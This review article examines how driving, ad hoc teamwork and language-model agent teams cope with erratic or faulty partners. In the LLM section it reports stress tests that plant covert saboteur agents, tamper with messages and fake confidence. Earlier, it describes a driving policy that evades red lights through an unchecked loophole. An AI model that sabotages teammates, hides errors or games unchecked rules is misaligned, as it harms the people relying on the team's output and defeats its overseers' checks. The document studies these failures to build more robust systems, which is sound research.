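Even these small shares give every learner plenty of practice with erratic drivers. If 5% of drivers are prone to inattention, a group of 20 nearby drivers will include at least one of them 64% of the time, although most of these inattention-prone drivers will be driving normally at any given moment.

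Surprising events also count for more in GigaFlow than in ordinary training. The algorithm compares how well each action turned out with the network's prediction, and discards the steps where the difference was negligible. This removes about 80% of the data, mostly uneventful driving, so sudden stops and near misses probably make up a larger share of what remains. In a shorter training run without this filter, the policy levelled off at a substantially lower score on one benchmark. A rare bad partner has little influence on an average training score, and the filter may partly solve this problem.

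The policy has no memory, however, so it can't take into account that the car ahead braked for no reason ten seconds ago. The best it can do is keep a safe margin from everyone.

### How often the policy crashed

GigaFlow's drivers covered 1.6 billion km in training, or about 9,500 years of driving. This took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors and cost under $8,000.

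In a long test afterwards, the trained drivers averaged 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. But all 50 drivers in each simulation used the same policy, with settings that put safety first. The traffic lights also followed a normal pattern, and the simulator no longer added random disturbances to the cars' movements. The result therefore shows how safely careful copies of the policy drive together, but is little evidence of how they would cope with a reckless driver using a different policy.

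Two benchmarks tested the policy among unfamiliar cars. Both start from recordings of real traffic and then use versions of the car-following formula IDM to control the surrounding vehicles. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision:

| Benchmark | Scenes | Collisions | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 1,118 | 15 | 9 from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, 4 from pedestrians walking into the car, 2 from others breaking traffic-light rules |
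| Waymax | 44,097 | 187 | About 104 from other cars' behaviour, such as swerving into the car, about 78 from scenes that began with a collision, 5 at fault and avoidable |

Five avoidable collisions in 44,097 scenes is about one in 8,800. Each scene lasts eight seconds, so the scenes total about 98 hours of driving, with one avoidable collision about every 20 hours. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 17.5 years, because the scenes include merges and difficult turns, but it suggests that the longer figure depends heavily on the other cars behaving well.

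The 104 collisions that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blamed on other cars matter more here than the five they blamed on the policy, because in each of the 104 another vehicle did something the policy couldn't cope with. The researchers watched these collisions and judged them unavoidable, but didn't report whether any other policy could have prevented them. A driver who leaves more room might have avoided some.

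Even so, the policy did well in IDM traffic, which was not part of its training. The plain self-play policy in BehaviorBench caused collisions in 4% of scenes with IDM cars, while GigaFlow's policy was involved in a collision in only 0.4% of the Waymax scenes. Distelzweig and colleagues consider reward conditioning a compelling answer to the problem they found. However, BehaviorBench used deliberately difficult scenes, and GigaFlow's policy had about 30 times as much driving experience.

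### Was it the variety or the scale?

GigaFlow's method for varying traffic stayed the same throughout training, and the policy kept improving with experience. In one test, an obstruction forces several motorway lanes into one. After 10^9 training steps, the cars avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 10^11 steps, all got through reliably. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) likewise reports that performance rises in proportion to the amount of self-play.

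In BehaviorBench, though, more practice didn't steadily reduce collisions with IDM cars. Perhaps practice helps a policy master the traffic it trains in, while the variety of that traffic determines how much of that skill carries over to unfamiliar traffic. GigaFlow had a lot of both practice and variety, so we can't tell from its success which mattered more.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* reports ablations, which are repeat experiments with one feature removed, run with about 30% of the full run's computing time. They include versions without random reward weights, without reward conditioning, and without random variation in how the cars handle. Because these versions have the same computing budget, comparing them can separate the effect of varied driving styles from the effect of scale. But no version removes only the inattentive and braking drivers. The benchmarks also contain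 few such drivers, so a policy could score well on them and still handle other drivers' mistakes badly.

Reward conditioning has a second advantage that could confound such comparisons. After training, a tester can give the conditioned policy the reward weights of a very careful driver, which is not possible with a policy trained on one moderate collision penalty. If the conditioned policy crashes less, the reason may be those weights rather than the unruly traffic it trained in.

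### The Tartu version

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, built a similar system on a detailed map of Tartu, the Estonian city where they hope to use it. They also gave drivers random reward weights, but their networks were about a tenth of the size and had much less experience. They trained two policies with different network designs, Deep Sets and Transformer:

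| Policy | Driving in training | Waymax scenes with a collision | CARLA driving score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GigaFlow | 9,500 years | 0.43% | 93 |
| Tartu, Deep Sets | 630 years | 4.32% | 30 |
| Tartu, Transformer | 57 years | 2.20% | 29 |

The Transformer had a tenth of the Deep Sets network's experience but crashed about half as often, so experience alone doesn't explain these results. Most of the gap in CARLA scores also had little to do with other drivers. The Transformer collided with other vehicles about as rarely as GigaFlow's policy did, and it scored lower mainly because it strayed from its route, got stuck, drove past stop signs and ran red lights.

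Sisask and colleagues watched 110 of the red-light violations. In about 16% of them, the policy had learned to drive around the red stop line in the oncoming lane, which its training simulator didn't check. The team also suspected that the policy failed on tight turns because the Tartu map it trained on had few. GigaFlow's drivers had trained on altered versions of CARLA's own maps, so they had already encountered that kind of road.

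The Waymax results revealed more about how the policies dealt with other drivers. Of the 56 failures that Sisask and colleagues examined, 14% happened when a car in front or to the side braked and the policy hit it. In another 11%, the policy moved into an occupied lane and the car there ran into it. They concluded that their policies relied too heavily on other vehicles cooperating, even though the training traffic had included drivers with almost no penalty for crashing.

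Random reward weights alone therefore do not guarantee defensive driving. The team describes no equivalent of GigaFlow's inattentive and braking drivers, which might be part of the reason, but the smaller networks and shorter training are equally plausible explanations.

The training records also suggest a limit to how well a careful driver can avoid collisions. Weights for the collision penalty ranged from 0 to 1, so a tenth of drivers were reckless, with a weight below 0.1. These drivers were in 49% of collisions late in training, although only about 19% of randomly chosen pairs include one. If all pairs met equally often, a pair with a reckless driver was about four times as likely to collide as a pair without one. When one driver was reckless, the other's weight made little difference, except that two reckless drivers collided even more often. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding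 a collision takes cooperation, which limits what one driver can do alone.

### Drivers that look for weak spots

Random reward weights produce many unusual drivers that teach the learner nothing new. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies*, Marvi, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) instead trained some drivers to find situations that confuse the others.

The network's uncertainty was estimated by running it five times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its outputs differed. This estimate predicted failure well. Drivers in the most uncertain tenth failed in 15% of cases, compared with 1% in the least uncertain tenth.

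In each training episode, half the drivers were "probing" agents, which earned extra reward whenever the uncertainty of their three nearest neighbours rose. The reward depended on the increase, so they gained nothing by following a driver who was already confused. As the ordinary drivers learned to handle one awkward situation, the probing agents had to find another. In tests, all drivers used the ordinary role.

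The table compares this method with plain self-play and with a simplified version of GigaFlow's reward conditioning. "Success" is the score that Marvi and colleagues prefer, and all figures are percentages:

| Training method | Waymo success | Waymo collisions | nuPlan success | nuPlan collisions | Argoverse 2 success | Argoverse 2 collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-play | 99.3 | 1.9 | 98.0 | 9.6 | 78.0 | 9.7 |
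| Probing agents | 99.4 | 2.3 | 99.1 | 9.5 | 82.4 | 9.8 |
| Random reward weights | 94.7 | 4.6 | 91.8 | 11.0 | 69.4 | 11.2 |

Probing agents raised the success score on all three sets of scenes, but collision rates hardly changed. The method seems to have made the policy better at reaching its destination without making it safer. The success score is also hard to interpret. It supposedly requires reaching the goal without a collision, yet on nuPlan the success and collision rates add up to 109%, so they can't both be shares of the same drives.

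The experiment includes a rare test of how many difficult drivers are needed. A policy trained with 25% probing agents did as well as one trained with 50%, while 75% led to worse and less consistent results. A minority was therefore enough, but Marvi and colleagues didn't test a share below 25%.

Random reward weights did worst in every column. Marvi and colleagues attribute this to a "diversity tax", in which a network that has to learn many driving styles does each one less well. Their version varied only three weights and trained for about five years of driving, compared with 9,500 years for GigaFlow. A small network with little practice may do worse with variety that a larger one can use.

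An earlier method with a similar aim had better safety results. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* reports significantly lower collision rates for simulated traffic in both ordinary and unfamiliar scenes.

### Training one car among scripted drivers

Mavrogiannis, Chandra and Manocha (2020), in *B-GAP*, created unruly traffic without self-play. They trained a single car on a simulated motorway with conservative and aggressive drivers. A program adjusted the simulated drivers' settings until their movements reached a target score for aggressiveness. The aggressive drivers kept a minimum distance of 2.5 m instead of 5 m. They would also change lanes even if the car behind had to brake at 9 m/s², while the conservative drivers accepted no more than 3 m/s².

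Mavrogiannis and colleagues found that the car did better in dense traffic than one trained in the simulator's default traffic, where all the drivers behaved alike. This early result supports training in varied traffic, but each driver behaved consistently, as in Valiente and colleagues' experiments, so the car got no practice responding to other drivers' mistakes.

*DriveZero* (2026), from the carmaker Xiaomi EV, also trains one car at a time by default. IDM controls most of the surrounding vehicles, a few may follow a rule that makes them brake in front of the car being trained, and pedestrians replay recorded movements. The policy averaged 93.0 out of 100 over several versions of the nuPlan benchmark, which is higher than the score for replaying what the human drivers did. A policy can therefore score very high without self-play.

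The Xiaomi team also tried self-play, letting the policy control some of the surrounding cars during training, an idea it took from GigaFlow. The benefit on nuPlan was small, but the team still uses self-play for the version that drives on real roads. The team thinks the benefit was small because IDM controls the other cars in nuPlan, so a policy gains little there from dealing well with more natural drivers. If so, much of the evidence on varied traffic comes from tests that could hardly detect its benefits.

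### Half an hour of recorded driving

The conventions of self-play drivers can also clash with human ones. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the scenes the car on the main road gave way, the opposite of the rule for human drivers. Adding reckless drivers might not correct such a habit, because the habit would still work with the rest of the traffic.

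Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tried a different remedy in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. They first trained a small network to imitate recordings from the Waymo dataset, then trained a driving policy by self-play, with a penalty for actions to which this network assigned low probability. The rest of the reward was +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. All the policies trained for about 63 years of simulated driving.

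In the test, the other road users replayed recorded human movements. The figures are percentages of scenes:

| Recorded driving used | Collisions the policy caused | All collisions | Left the road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 2.7 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| 10 minutes | 1.4 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| 3 hours | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| 30 hours | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 97.6 |

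Adding half an hour of recorded human driving to extensive self-play cut by two-thirds the number of collisions that the policy caused. The resulting policy did better than an imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings without self-play, which caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes.

The overall improvement was much smaller. With half an hour of recordings, total collisions fell by only about a quarter, because collisions that the policy didn't cause rose from 0.6% to 1.3%. In some of these, the policy's car may have stopped to let someone pass and been hit by a replayed car. The policy also left the road more often, and its success rate hardly changed. Three hours or more of recordings gave a clearer benefit.

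*SPACeR* (2025) had already anchored self-play to human behaviour, using a large model of human driving. Cornelisse and colleagues showed that much less data can be enough. Their imitation model copied only the vehicle that recorded each scene, so it learned how one well-behaved car drives and not how to respond to bad drivers. The method makes a policy's driving more compatible with ordinary human traffic, which is a different problem from coping with the rare inattentive driver.

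### What a few reckless drivers add

GigaFlow shows that a policy can learn to drive very well even when a small minority of the agents in training are faulty. Its drivers merged smoothly and outscored earlier systems on several benchmarks. They might instead have learned to stop and wait whenever another car came near, much as erratic hunters can make a stag hunt not worth attempting. Driving may be more forgiving than the stag hunt because a car usually needs only a few neighbours to cooperate, and it can slow down when one of them doesn't.

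No one knows whether the faulty minority made the policy any safer. The evidence for other parts of training is better, though far from complete. GigaFlow's policy improved with more practice under the same training recipe, and adding recorded driving to a fixed amount of self-play reduced the collisions that a policy caused. A wider range of driving styles helped in *B-GAP* but hurt in Marvi and colleagues' short training runs. The Tartu policy's trouble with tight turns suggests that more varied maps may help too, but that study didn't vary the maps.

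GigaFlow would make the ideal experiment affordable. Researchers could train policies with six shares of faulty drivers, from 0 to 20%, keeping the reward weights, maps and computing time the same. They could then test every policy among drivers with a fault that was absent from training, such as the distraction that Mo and colleagues simulated. The training would cost roughly $43,000 at the prices that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report, assuming three runs for each share and 30% of the full computing time per run, as in GigaFlow's ablations.

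## Can an agent recognise an erratic partner and adjust?

An agent can often identify an unfamiliar partner within a few moves if the partner behaves like a type the agent already knows. Most methods for doing this assume that the partner is trying to help, and researchers mostly test them with partners that are trying to help. Even quick recognition comes too late if the partner's first mistake causes a crash.

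### Joining a team of strangers

Ad hoc teamwork means cooperating with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) posed it as a challenge for AI researchers in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, using the example of a cyclist who falls in a park abroad. Several strangers rush over, all wanting to help. Somebody has to call an ambulance, check the cyclist's breathing and look for a doctor, but nobody knows who can do what, and they may not share a language.

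Stone and colleagues also proposed a way to compare agents. A tester takes a team that already reaches a minimum score, removes one member at random and puts the new agent in its place. The better agent is the one whose teams score more over many such swaps. This test would therefore include an erratic teammate only in teams that reach the minimum score despite it.

*A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) lists three assumptions behind the field: the agents could not coordinate beforehand, the learner can't change its teammates' policies, and every teammate is working towards the common goal. Teammates may have their own aims as long as these don't conflict with the team's. For example, a footballer who dribbles instead of passing may look unhelpful but is still trying to score. A learner that assumes a common goal will look for a sensible purpose behind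 an erratic agent's behaviour, even if there is none.

### Inferring a partner's type

The usual approach is to give the agent a list of partner types, each defined by how likely the partner is to make each move. The agent starts with a probability for each type and updates it after every move using Bayes' rule.

Suppose that 5% of partners are erratic. An orderly partner does something unexpected in 10% of its moves, and an erratic one in 80%. The update is simplest in terms of odds:

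new odds of erratic = old odds × (chance of the move if erratic / chance of the move if orderly)

The odds that a partner is erratic start at 5 to 95. An unexpected move multiplies them by 0.8/0.1, or 8, and an expected move multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22.

| Partner's moves so far | Chance that it is erratic |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| One unexpected | 30% |
| Two unexpected | 77% |
| Three unexpected | 96% |
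| One unexpected, then one expected | 9% |
| Three unexpected, then one expected | 86% |

The agent's judgement of its partner depends heavily on the probability it starts with. Mirsky and colleagues note that researchers often treat all types as equally likely at first. With only these two types, the agent would start with a 50% probability that its partner is erratic, and a single unexpected move would raise that to 89%. But if only 5% of partners are erratic, 70% of those that make an unexpected first move are orderly, and the agent would needlessly give up on them.

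In a large group, a single odd move is even weaker evidence that a partner is erratic. If an agent has 49 partners and one is erratic, about five of the orderly ones do something unexpected at each step. After three steps, though, the erratic partner has a 51% chance of having made three unexpected moves in a row, while the expected number of orderly partners who have done so is only 0.05. An agent with a short memory can therefore find a rare erratic partner fairly quickly, as long as it tracks each partner separately. Savcı's agents averaged everyone's behaviour together and had trouble noticing a single free-rider.

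### When the first mistake is fatal

In a cooking game, three unexpected moves cost a few seconds. A merging car may not get to see three.

In the earlier merging example, the car gains 5 points for squeezing in and loses 500 for a collision. If orderly drivers always make room and erratic ones fail to 80% of the time, merging is worthwhile only when the chance that the driver is erratic is below 1.25%. At 5%, the car should wait. If it first sees the driver do something ordinary, such as keep a steady speed, the chance falls to 1.2% and merging is barely worthwhile. After two ordinary moves, the chance is below 0.3%. When mistakes are this serious, the agent should start out careful and relax as evidence of orderly behaviour builds up, whereas in the kitchen it can start by cooperating.

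Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025), in *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, apply caution earlier, before the agent meets its teammates. Their method takes recordings of past interactions, several candidate policies and a list of possible teammate types. For each candidate, it calculates a lower bound on some desired behaviour, such as how often the agents agree. It then returns the candidate with the highest estimated reward among those whose bound is high enough, or "No Solution" if there are none.

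In one test, three agents had to choose the same move to advance along a chain. The method never chose a policy that fell short of the requirement, while a baseline that used only estimated reward did so 10% to 25% of the time. However, the method often returns no policy. In a larger foraging game, it returned one only about 75% of the time, even with 10,000 recorded episodes.

This guarantee covers the average over many episodes, so a policy can meet it and still crash occasionally. It also assumes that teammates keep behaving as they did in the recordings, which an erratic teammate is unlikely to do.

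### Partners that match no known type

An agent using Bayes' rule divides all of its belief among the partner types on its list. If a partner matches none of them, the agent eventually becomes almost certain that the partner is whichever type fits least badly.

An agent that knows only orderly and random partners can mistake a stalled partner for a random one. A random partner with six possible actions stands still a sixth of the time, while an orderly one with work to do might stand still 2% of the time. Each step without movement therefore multiplies the odds of "random" by about eight. The mistake may not matter if the agent would do the work alone in either case, but it does matter if the agent keeps well away from a partner that it could safely walk past. As a safeguard, the agent can check how well the type it thinks most likely predicts the partner's moves, and fall back on a cautious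 policy if the predictions are poor.

*RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) shows that recognition can work well when the partners come from a set of known teams. The agent joins a team in a grid world where it sees only the 5 × 5 squares around it and gets no direct information about its teammates' actions. A neural network trained on recordings of earlier games estimates which known team the agent has joined and which task the team is doing. The agent has a trained policy for each possibility and blends these policies according to the estimates.

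Ribeiro and colleagues ran 12,544 trials of their agents and the comparison agents in foraging and hunting games. They scored each agent on a scale where 0 matches the performance of a random agent and 1 matches that of the team member it replaced, and counted 0.9 as near-optimal. One version of RecBayes reached 0.9 in 10 of 12 settings and the other in 11. When only the team was unknown, both versions scored at least 0.93.

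The scale can give a high score to an agent much slower than the original member, because random agents are extremely slow. In the larger foraging game, when only the task was unknown, one version averaged 34 steps to the original member's 9 but still scored 0.94. Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately exclude unfamiliar teams. The network's estimates always add up to 100% across the known possibilities, so the network would have to mistake an erratic team for a known one.

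### Partners that change

Type inference usually assumes that a partner's type stays the same. In the worked example, ten expected moves in a row reduce the odds of "erratic" to about one in 65 million. If the partner then breaks down, the agent must see nine unexpected moves in a row before it considers the partner more likely to be erratic than orderly.

The agent can react faster if it assumes that an orderly partner has, say, a 1% chance of becoming erratic before each move. After a long orderly spell, one unexpected move then raises the agent's estimate of the chance that the partner is erratic to 9%, a second to 48% and a third to 88%. But even if the partner stays orderly, the estimate for the next move never falls below about 1.3%, just over the 1.25% limit in the merging example. If partners can fail that often without warning, relying on them in that merge isn't worthwhile, however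 long the agent has watched them.

In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026), an agent reconsiders its partner's strategy at every step of an Overcooked game. Ni and colleagues trained ten partners with different rewards, grouped those that worked well together, and trained a specialist to cooperate with each group. The agent's "theory of mind" consists of networks that predict the partner's next task, such as fetching an onion or delivering soup. The agent compares a general prediction with predictions tuned to each group, and the specialist for the group whose prediction is closest to the general one chooses the next move. At the start of a game, the agent has no evidence about its partner, so it picks a specialist at random.

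In six of seven kitchens, this method did at least as well with new partners as a single policy trained with all ten partners. It did so in all seven when the agents saw only part of the kitchen. In the hardest kitchen, adding training partners helped this method more than it helped the single policy.

Ni and colleagues tried basing the choice on only the most recent steps, which should help when a partner switches strategy. Longer memories generally worked better. But the test partners had finished training and kept the same policy throughout, so the experiment measured the benefit of more evidence but not the harm from reacting slowly to a breakdown.

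The prediction networks also learn from examples in which players finish what they start and don't press the wrong button. An erratic partner may abandon tasks or press the wrong button, and then its moves reveal little about what it will do next.

### Is cooperation worth attempting?

Recognising an erratic partner is useful only if it changes what the agent should do. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, studied this decision with partners that are consistent but may want different things. In one game, two agents earn up to 1 point each by meeting in a corner that both of them want. An agent can instead go to the centre alone for 0.2 points. Going to a corner is worthwhile if the partner is more than 20% likely to turn up there. An agent could therefore be fairly sure that its partner is erratic and still do best by trying to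 cooperate. In the two-player stag hunt described earlier, cooperating was worthwhile only if the partner helped at least 75% of the time.

Agents can go wrong by pursuing a joint goal the partner doesn't share or by working alone when the partner would have helped. When the partner wanted none of the same corners, cooperation was futile, but agents trained with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, kept attempting it and went to the centre less than 30% of the time.

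Taylor-Davies and colleagues propose GRILL, a method that learns from recordings how to pursue each goal and then learns from rewards which goal to choose. In a foraging game with three kinds of fruit, over 90% of the goals it pursued were both rewarding and achievable. But it was slightly worse than the three comparison methods at taking opportunities to cooperate, so in avoiding futile cooperation it also missed some useful cooperation.

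Each partner in these games displayed a noisy signal of what it wanted. When the signal was fairly clear, adding a network that predicts the partner's actions raised GRILL's reward in the foraging game by only 5.5%, compared with 95% when the signal was very noisy and 143% when there was none. Watching a partner's behaviour therefore matters most when the partner gives no other clue, which is likely with an erratic one. But all the partners behaved consistently, and a network can't learn to predict moves that have no pattern.

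### Several trained agents and a few strangers

Most ad hoc teamwork research trains one agent to join a group of strangers. The case of a small erratic minority is the opposite, because most of the team has trained together. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), by Wang, Rahman and colleagues, covers the cases in between. In their example, lifting a box takes three warehouse robots, some of which may come from another company. The only assumption about the outsiders is that they aren't deliberately working against the team, so they may be erratic.

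A small game shows why training one agent and copying it isn't enough. Three players each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one player chooses 1. One player is an outsider who chooses 1 at random a third of the time. If the other two are copies of the same policy and choose independently, their best policy is also to choose 1 a third of the time, which wins 4/9 of games. If one of them always chooses 1 and the other always chooses 0, the team wins whenever the outsider chooses 0, which is 2/3 of the time.

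The advantage of assigned roles grows as the outsider becomes a smaller part of the team. In a team of fifty where one outsider has a 2% chance of choosing 1, the other 49 players win at most 37% of games as independent copies and 98% with assigned roles. Players with assigned roles don't need to predict the outsider, because they have no uncertainty about one another.

Wang and colleagues' training method, POAM, gives each trained agent a network that summarises its teammates' behaviour from the agent's own observations. They tested it on a task with three hunters and on four StarCraft battles, mixing trained agents with members of five other teams. POAM outperformed the alternatives in three of the five tasks. In the battles of eight units against nine and ten against eleven, a version without the summary eventually did about as well. Both versions scored lower with agents they had not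 trained with, although POAM kept a clear lead in the same three tasks.

The outsiders came from teams trained to win the same battles, so they were competent fighters with different conventions. The main results also pool teams with different numbers of outsiders, so they provide little evidence about teams with only one.

A later method, *Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), generally did better than POAM on these tasks. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory, to divide credit for the team's reward according to what each member contributes. This could help agents learn alongside an erratic teammate, but the tests didn't include one.

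### Faults that could get worse

A team may cope well with a faulty agent only because the agent hasn't yet behaved as badly as it could. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) separates how well the team copes from how harmful the agent has been so far. In its model, a central policy plans everyone's actions, and a fixed but unknown group of Byzantine agents can see the plan and replace their own part of it. The policy learns from the rewards and visible results, without finding out who was faulty or what they did.

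Suppose that the best policy can guarantee 60 points per episode whatever the faulty agents do. The current policy earns 75 points against their actual behaviour, but it would earn only 20 against the most harmful behaviour possible. Sun and Wang define three quantities, which they add up over all episodes:

| Quantity | Definition | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Return regret | Best guarantee minus what the team earned | 60 − 75 = −15 |
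| Response gap | What the team earned minus its own worst case | 75 − 20 = 55 |
| Security regret | Best guarantee minus the team's own worst case | 60 − 20 = 40 |

Security regret is always the sum of the other two. The team in this example appears to perform better than it needs to, but it is very vulnerable.

A team can't discover from its results alone where an erratic partner could disrupt its work. Suppose a faulty robot could block the left corridor in one warehouse and the right corridor in another, but so far has blocked neither. Every delivery succeeds in both warehouses, so the team can't tell which one it is in. Whatever it does, it will use the vulnerable corridor at least half the time on average in at least one of them. Sun and Wang prove that no learning method can rule out this kind of exposure from rewards and visible results.

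An agent that only makes random mistakes will usually leave a large response gap. A team that has learned to work with it may cope well with more of the same mistakes but have no defence against a saboteur. This weakness may never matter if the fault is certain to stay random. In a simulator, testers can estimate the gap by training a saboteur against the finished policy and comparing the scores.

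Sun and Wang also describe a learning method whose average return regret per episode shrinks towards zero or below as episodes accumulate, however the faulty agents behave. Unlike the belief-based teams that Li and colleagues trained, the method does not identify which agents are faulty. The result is purely theoretical and relies on a planning step that nobody has shown how to compute efficiently. The bound on total regret also grows with the square root of the number of possible joint plans. With five actions per agent, that square root is 3,125 for a team of ten and about 3 × 10^17 for a team of fifty.

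## Do teams of language-model agents have the same weakness?

One faulty member can do serious harm in a team of language-model agents, mostly when no other agent does the same job or checks its work. Teams whose members each attempt the whole task cope much better with random mistakes, because correct answers match each other more often than wrong ones do. But language-model agents also copy one another's misconduct, and adding more agents doesn't prevent that.

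### Agents that read and write

A language-model agent uses a model such as GPT-4 to decide what to write or do next. A developer gives each agent a role through written instructions, called a prompt, and passes messages between the agents. In a software team, for example, one agent may write code and another may test it.

Developers usually build these teams from existing general-purpose models, often several copies of the same one, that have never trained together. The agents have had no chance to learn, as a car does in self-play, that the others will always make room. They can also read a teammate's reasoning, ask a question and reject the answer, which a StarCraft unit can't do. Their weakness is more likely to be that they believe what a teammate writes.

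### One faulty member in a small team

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tested six existing systems of two to five agents on writing code, solving trick arithmetic problems, translating sentences and judging the quality of answers. The researchers made one agent faulty at a time, without telling the others.

They did this in two ways. In the first, a language model rewrote an agent's prompt so that the agent kept doing its job but introduced errors that were hard to notice. In the second, a program intercepted the agent's messages and replaced a fifth of the lines with wrong ones. The first method is closer to sabotage, because the agent hides its errors, and the second is closer to a malfunction.

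| Team structure | How the agents communicate | Average loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | Some discuss the task while another oversees them | 5.5% |
| Flat | All exchange messages as equals | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' result to the overseeing agent, which sees several versions of the answer. In the linear teams, the faulty agent was the only one writing code. Duplicate work may therefore matter more than having someone in charge. One linear and one flat system could only write code, the task that suffered most from errors, and this may have widened the gap. The size of the losses is also uncertain, because the paper's conclusion gives larger losses for hierarchical teams (12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods).

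Obvious errors often did less harm than subtle ones. In three systems, raising the share of wrong lines in a message from 40% to 60% improved the results, because the other agents noticed and asked for corrections. Sometimes an inserted error led a teammate to request a fix that also removed an older mistake. But a comment that a bug had been corrected could mislead all six systems into accepting faulty code.

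The researchers then added two kinds of reviewing. They told every agent to challenge the messages it received, and they added an inspector that checked and corrected all messages. The table shows the percentage of coding problems that a linear team of three solved:

| Fault | No reviewing | Agents challenge messages | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 74.6 | 76.4 | 76.8 |
| Rewritten prompt | 43.3 | 70.7 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
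| Altered messages | 40.9 | 72.0 | 67.7 | 73.8 |

With a rewritten prompt, the two kinds of reviewing together recovered 96.4% of the lost performance, without reducing performance when every agent worked properly. All the agents ran on the same model, so the others could do the faulty agent's job and mainly needed to be told to check its work.

### When only one colleague knows

Reviewing is harder when the faulty agent has information that nobody else has. A different team, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), built 1,000 tasks for *Beyond Perfect Teammates* in which a main agent must choose among three candidates using facts that only its colleagues hold. In each test, one colleague gave a poor first reply. For example, when the main agent asked about a security clearance in March, the colleague might report a failed one from April. The main agent could still get the right information by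 asking again for exactly what it needed.

The table gives the percentage of tasks that four of the thirteen models got right:

| Main agent | Reliable colleagues | Reply about the wrong thing | Incomplete reply | No reply at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 90.7 | 95.7 | 95.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3 | 74.1 | 88.5 | 99.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 45.8 | 77.0 | 97.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 90.4 | 11.6 | 64.6 | 87.5 |

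All four models coped well when a colleague didn't reply, which is easy to notice. Plausible but wrong replies did far more damage. In more than half of those cases, GPT-5.6 Sol never asked a follow-up question that could have corrected the mistake. Claude Opus 5 did almost as well with wrong replies as it usually did, even though the two models scored nearly the same with reliable colleagues. As in the MARL teams with one disturbed member, good results under normal conditions were a poor guide to robustness.

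### Why more agents can help

Having more agents helps when each one can attempt the whole task. In *ResMAS*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied teams that discuss a question for a few rounds and then vote. In each round, every agent had the same probability p of giving a random answer. The researchers averaged accuracy over six values of p from 0 to 1 and divided the result by the accuracy without faults.

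This score generally rose with the number of agents and the number of links through which they saw one another's answers. On hard maths problems, teams built with the researchers' own method scored about 0.81 with ten agents and 0.85 with twenty. Both scores are close to the limit of 0.9, which a team would reach if its accuracy stayed the same until every agent answered at random.

A calculation shows how this is possible. Suppose 20 agents vote, and each has an 80% chance of answering at random and otherwise answers correctly. Random answers to a maths problem hardly ever match, so two right answers are usually enough to win. The chance of at least two right answers is 93%, compared with 62% in a team of ten. If all the faulty agents gave the same wrong answer, the right one would need 11 of the 20 votes, and the chance of that is below 0.1%. Whether the errors differ therefore matters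 much more than how many agents are wrong.

Zhou and colleagues gave all the agents the same error rate, so no agent was persistently erratic. An agent that answered randomly in one round could recover in the next by reading its neighbours' answers.

### Staying correct with six faulty agents out of seven

Traditional methods of reaching agreement generally work only if fewer than a third of the machines are Byzantine. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* that a team of seven language-model agents reached the right answer every time, even when six of them were faulty. A small added program estimated each agent's confidence from the activity inside its model, and the team chose the answer with the highest average confidence.

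The six "faulty" agents were weaker models that answered as well as they could. For each type of task, the researchers picked ten questions that the stronger model usually got right and the weaker one often got wrong. At the start of the main test, one answer in seven was right, so the team only had to recognise the right one. That ratio fits a strong agent that was always right and six weak ones that were always wrong.

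In preliminary tests, the weaker agents were often right too. In a fully connected team, 63% of the first answers to maths questions were correct. Even if the strong agent never made a mistake, the weaker agents must have been right about 57% of the time.

These tasks therefore need only one competent agent. By contrast, a stag hunt that needs all ten hunters fails if six don't turn up, however well the other four recognise one another.

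Relying on confidence also gives a single agent a lot of power. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with four strong agents, two weak ones and one that claimed complete confidence in answers from a weak model. On 30 commonsense questions, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17% when all seven agents could communicate. The seventh agent's false confidence was deliberate sabotage, but a faulty model that was overconfident by mistake could do similar damage.

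Lee and colleagues propose a method in which each agent scores its neighbours' answers itself, discards up to three that score lower than its own, and revises its answer using the rest. With this method, the strong agents' accuracy on the commonsense questions hardly changed, from 83% to 82%. In a harder test on competition maths, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol faced three saboteurs. The majority answer was right 93% of the time with this method, compared with 10% when the team relied on stated confidence.

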